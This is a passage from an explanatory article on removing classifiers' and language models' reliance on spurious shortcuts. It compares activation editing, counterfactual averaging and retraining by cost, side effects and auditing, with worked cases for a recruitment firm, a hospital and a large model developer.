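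The calculation doesn't fit two of the methods, activation editing and CAPT. Editing activations adds almost no computation per query. In a typical transformer layer with activations of 4,096 numbers, removing one direction adds roughly one operation for every 25,000 that the layer already performs. Retraining therefore never saves computation overall compared with this method, and is worth doing only if it works better. CAPT keeps requiring extra computation after training, because Gui and Ji also rewrite every question when the model is in use.

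### Several shortcuts at once

The number of model runs grows quickly if you average over every combination of values. Five shortcuts with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 versions of every input, or 31 extra runs per input. In the example above, this lowers the break-even point from 60,000 queries to about 1,900, or from 20,000 to about 650 with an editor.

Testing for even one named shortcut can require controlling for others. When Matton and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, they scored every version twice, with the answer letters swapped the second time, in case a model was biased toward one letter. With three opinions and two letter assignments, each solution required six runs.

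Testing takes less work than repairing, because measuring each shortcut's effect separately takes only five edits per input. Those edits would miss some interactions, for example if gender mattered only in texts with a certain tone.

Repair can take less computation too if the shortcuts don't interact. Suppose each of the five shortcuts adds 1 to the log-odds when its value is favourable and subtracts 1 when it is unfavourable, and the relevant content contributes 0.4. An input with three favourable values and two unfavourable ones has log-odds of 1.4. Reversing all five values gives −0.6, and the average of the two is 0.4, the same as the average over all 32 versions. An input with five favourable values gives 5.4 and −4.6, which also average to 0.4. Two versions are enough only when the shortcuts' effects are additive and the user averages log-odds instead of probabilities. Running all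 32 versions on a few hundred inputs would show whether the effects are close enough to additive.

Retraining has a similar problem if it depends on real examples from every group. With five independent shortcuts that each match the label 95% of the time, only one example in 3.2 million conflicts with all five. Training on edited copies avoids this because each copy can have a random combination of shortcut values, so the training set doesn't need to grow 32-fold.

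### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increases reliance on others. They made images by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The classifier had to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) matched the type of car in 95% of training images, and so did the second object (a fire hydrant or a cow).

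The table compares ordinary training with two ways of using labels. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. The first column shows accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data. The other columns show how many points accuracy falls when one or both cues point to the wrong class.

| Training | Accuracy, same mix | Fall, background misleads | Fall, object misleads | Fall, both mislead |
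|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Subsampling, background labels | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining, both labels | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When four methods used labels for only one shortcut, the accuracy drop for the other became 1.21 to 3.90 times as large. Last-layer retraining had the smallest increases, at 1.21 and 1.24 times. With labels for both shortcuts, all four methods reduced both drops but lost accuracy on the usual mix of images. Subsampling lost the most, probably because balancing all the groups leaves only about 1% of the data, as just 0.25% of the images in each class go against both cues.

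But a larger fall doesn't necessarily mean more reliance. Suppose the car's shape adds 1 to the log-odds of the right class, and the background and the object each add 3 when they point to that class and subtract 3 when they mislead. If only the object misleads, the total is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, and the classifier is right. If the classifier stops using the background, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, and it is wrong. It relies on the object as much as before, but the background no longer offsets the object's effect.

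The last column of the table fits this explanation. Removing reliance on the background roughly halved the fall on images where both cues mislead, from 68.5 to 35.8 points. That is almost the same as the fall when only the object misleads. Swapping the object in each image and measuring the change in log-odds would show whether reliance on the object had also grown.

Li and colleagues did something closer to this on ImageNet, where classifiers associate a watermark with cartons. They added a watermark to every test image, which lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 25.4 points. The drop was 25.9 points after training meant to reduce reliance on texture, and 25.0 after training meant to reduce reliance on backgrounds. The watermark's effect on recognising cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the difference is three images. This is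 weak evidence that fixing one shortcut made the classifiers rely more on another.

Averaging can cause the same loss of compensation. In the car example, averaging over both backgrounds gives the right class a probability of 0.37, so the repaired classifier misclassifies an input that the original classified correctly. But averaging doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model's response to the object stays the same. Retraining can change that response, and a classifier that has lost one easy cue may well learn to use another.

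Newer evidence on language models is only indirectly about shortcuts. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession in ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used a prompt, two ways of projecting a direction out of the activations, and a small edit to the weights. Their score combines how often a model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one and how evenly it chooses between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations.

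The score for the targeted kind of stereotype improved significantly in 20.6% of 160 runs, while the scores for the other kinds worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations. But a worse score may mean that the model became less coherent, as seven of the ten models did, rather than more biased. The interventions were also fairly ineffective on their own targets. The prompt and the two projections reduced the preference for stereotypes in 35 to 45% of runs, whereas an intervention with no systematic effect would do so in about half. The study didn't test projecting out a random direction, which would have shown how much of the damage came from disturbing the network in any way. It also didn't include retraining, so it can't show which method has worse side effects.

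By contrast, in models that process images and text, retraining against some shortcuts can also help with others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a benchmark of 124 spurious patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved performance on patterns absent from the training data but lowered overall performance. It is therefore worth measuring several suspected shortcuts, and ordinary performance, before and after any repair.

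### Auditing with a different editor

A retrained model can learn to recognise the output of the editor that made its training data, as in the earlier example of tidy punctuation. A test that uses the same editor can then miss the model's remaining reliance on the shortcut.

Matton and colleagues' balanced training data could contain such a clue. Their source had only 173 male paralegals in its training split, but the balanced training and validation sets needed 550, so Claude Opus must have created at least 377 from biographies of women. The researchers edited the same number of biographies in each occupation, so signs of editing alone can't predict the occupation. But if most of the edited attorneys were women, a model could still predict the occupation from signs of editing combined with gender.

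A second audit should therefore use an editor that leaves different traces, such as a rule, a person or a model from another developer. If the new editor gives a higher flip rate, the model may have learned to recognise the old editor's traces, or the new editor may be making more off-target changes. Running both editors on the model from before retraining helps to show which explanation is right. For example, if both gave a flip rate of 9% before retraining, but afterwards the old editor gives 1% and the new one 7%, the model most likely learned to recognise the old editor's work, because the new editor was no noisier than the old one at the start.

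Some disagreement is normal because editors may signal the same feature in different ways. Arcuschin and colleagues changed candidates' gender through pronouns, first names or explicit phrases such as "male Director". In four versions of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, usually without giving gender as a reason. Part of this spread could be chance. The largest estimate also came from a test that stopped early because the evidence was strong, and stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect.

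Real examples from rare groups can be used without an editor, so even a few dozen are a valuable check. The data should also come from where the model is used. Bai recommends that any deployed what-if forecasting tool report its confounding gap on that data.

### A user with API access only

Suppose a recruitment firm sorts 5,000 biographies a year with a commercial model whose API returns only text. The firm can't edit activations or calculate likelihood-based weights. It may not be able to retrain the model either, unless the provider offers that service.

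The firm can still run a paired test on several hundred biographies, with paraphrases as a control. If changing the gender has little more effect than paraphrasing, the model needs no repair. Otherwise, the firm can classify a male and a female version of every biography. It keeps the answer when the two agree and has a person decide when they don't, preferably without seeing the candidate's gender. With a flip rate of 8.5%, as in the earlier worked example, a person would decide 425 cases. This takes 5,000 extra queries and 5,000 edits a year, well below the break-even point of 20,000.

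The firm could also estimate probabilities by running each version ten times, but that takes 20 queries per biography and each estimate could still have a standard error of 16 percentage points. Referring disagreements to a person is simpler. The firm should repeat the paired test whenever the provider changes the model.

### A hospital with one classifier and few labels

Suppose a hospital processes 100 X-rays a day with a classifier that may rely on pacemakers. This scale requires little computation, but labelled scans are scarce. The hospital has only 100 of them, 25 for each combination of disease and pacemaker.

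With that few labels, muting units of a sparse autoencoder, as Ahsan and colleagues did, will probably work better than last-layer retraining. This method can also work with labelled images from a single class. The hospital could therefore collect scans of healthy patients with and without pacemakers, and staff could label the pacemakers without making new diagnoses. Training the autoencoder requires access to the network's activations, which the classifier's supplier may not provide.

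If the suspected shortcut were a tag in the corner of the scan, the hospital could cover that corner in every image, after checking that the cover itself doesn't change the predictions.

Checking the repair takes more labels than making it. If the classifier is right about 20 of 25 patients who have the disease but no pacemaker, its accuracy on that group is 80%, with a margin of error of about 16 points. With 200 such patients, the margin is under 6 points. This check is needed even if the parameters stay frozen, because the repair changes the diagnoses. The hospital could run the repaired classifier alongside the old one for a few months, without showing doctors the new results, and collect confirmed diagnoses for the rare groups.

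### A developer serving millions of queries

Suppose a developer's model answers 2 million queries a day, each 500 tokens long, and the developer can retrain it on 10 million tokens. After about 43 minutes of queries, retraining would have used less compute than averaging over two versions of each query. With 20 training runs, it would take about 14 hours to reach that point, or 5 hours if averaging also required an editor model of equal size.

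At this volume, the main question is how retraining affects the model's other abilities. For Bai's forecasting model, low-rank updates with replay limited the forgetting but removed less of the confounding. The developer will therefore probably have to try several retraining recipes and test ordinary performance after each.

Editing activations is worth testing first because it adds almost no computation per query and takes much less time to set up. If it removes most of the reliance without much loss elsewhere, the developer may not need to retrain. If it doesn't, the developer can average the model's predictions over edited inputs for the few uses where the shortcut does the most harm, such as screening job applicants, until a retrained model has passed an audit with a second editor.
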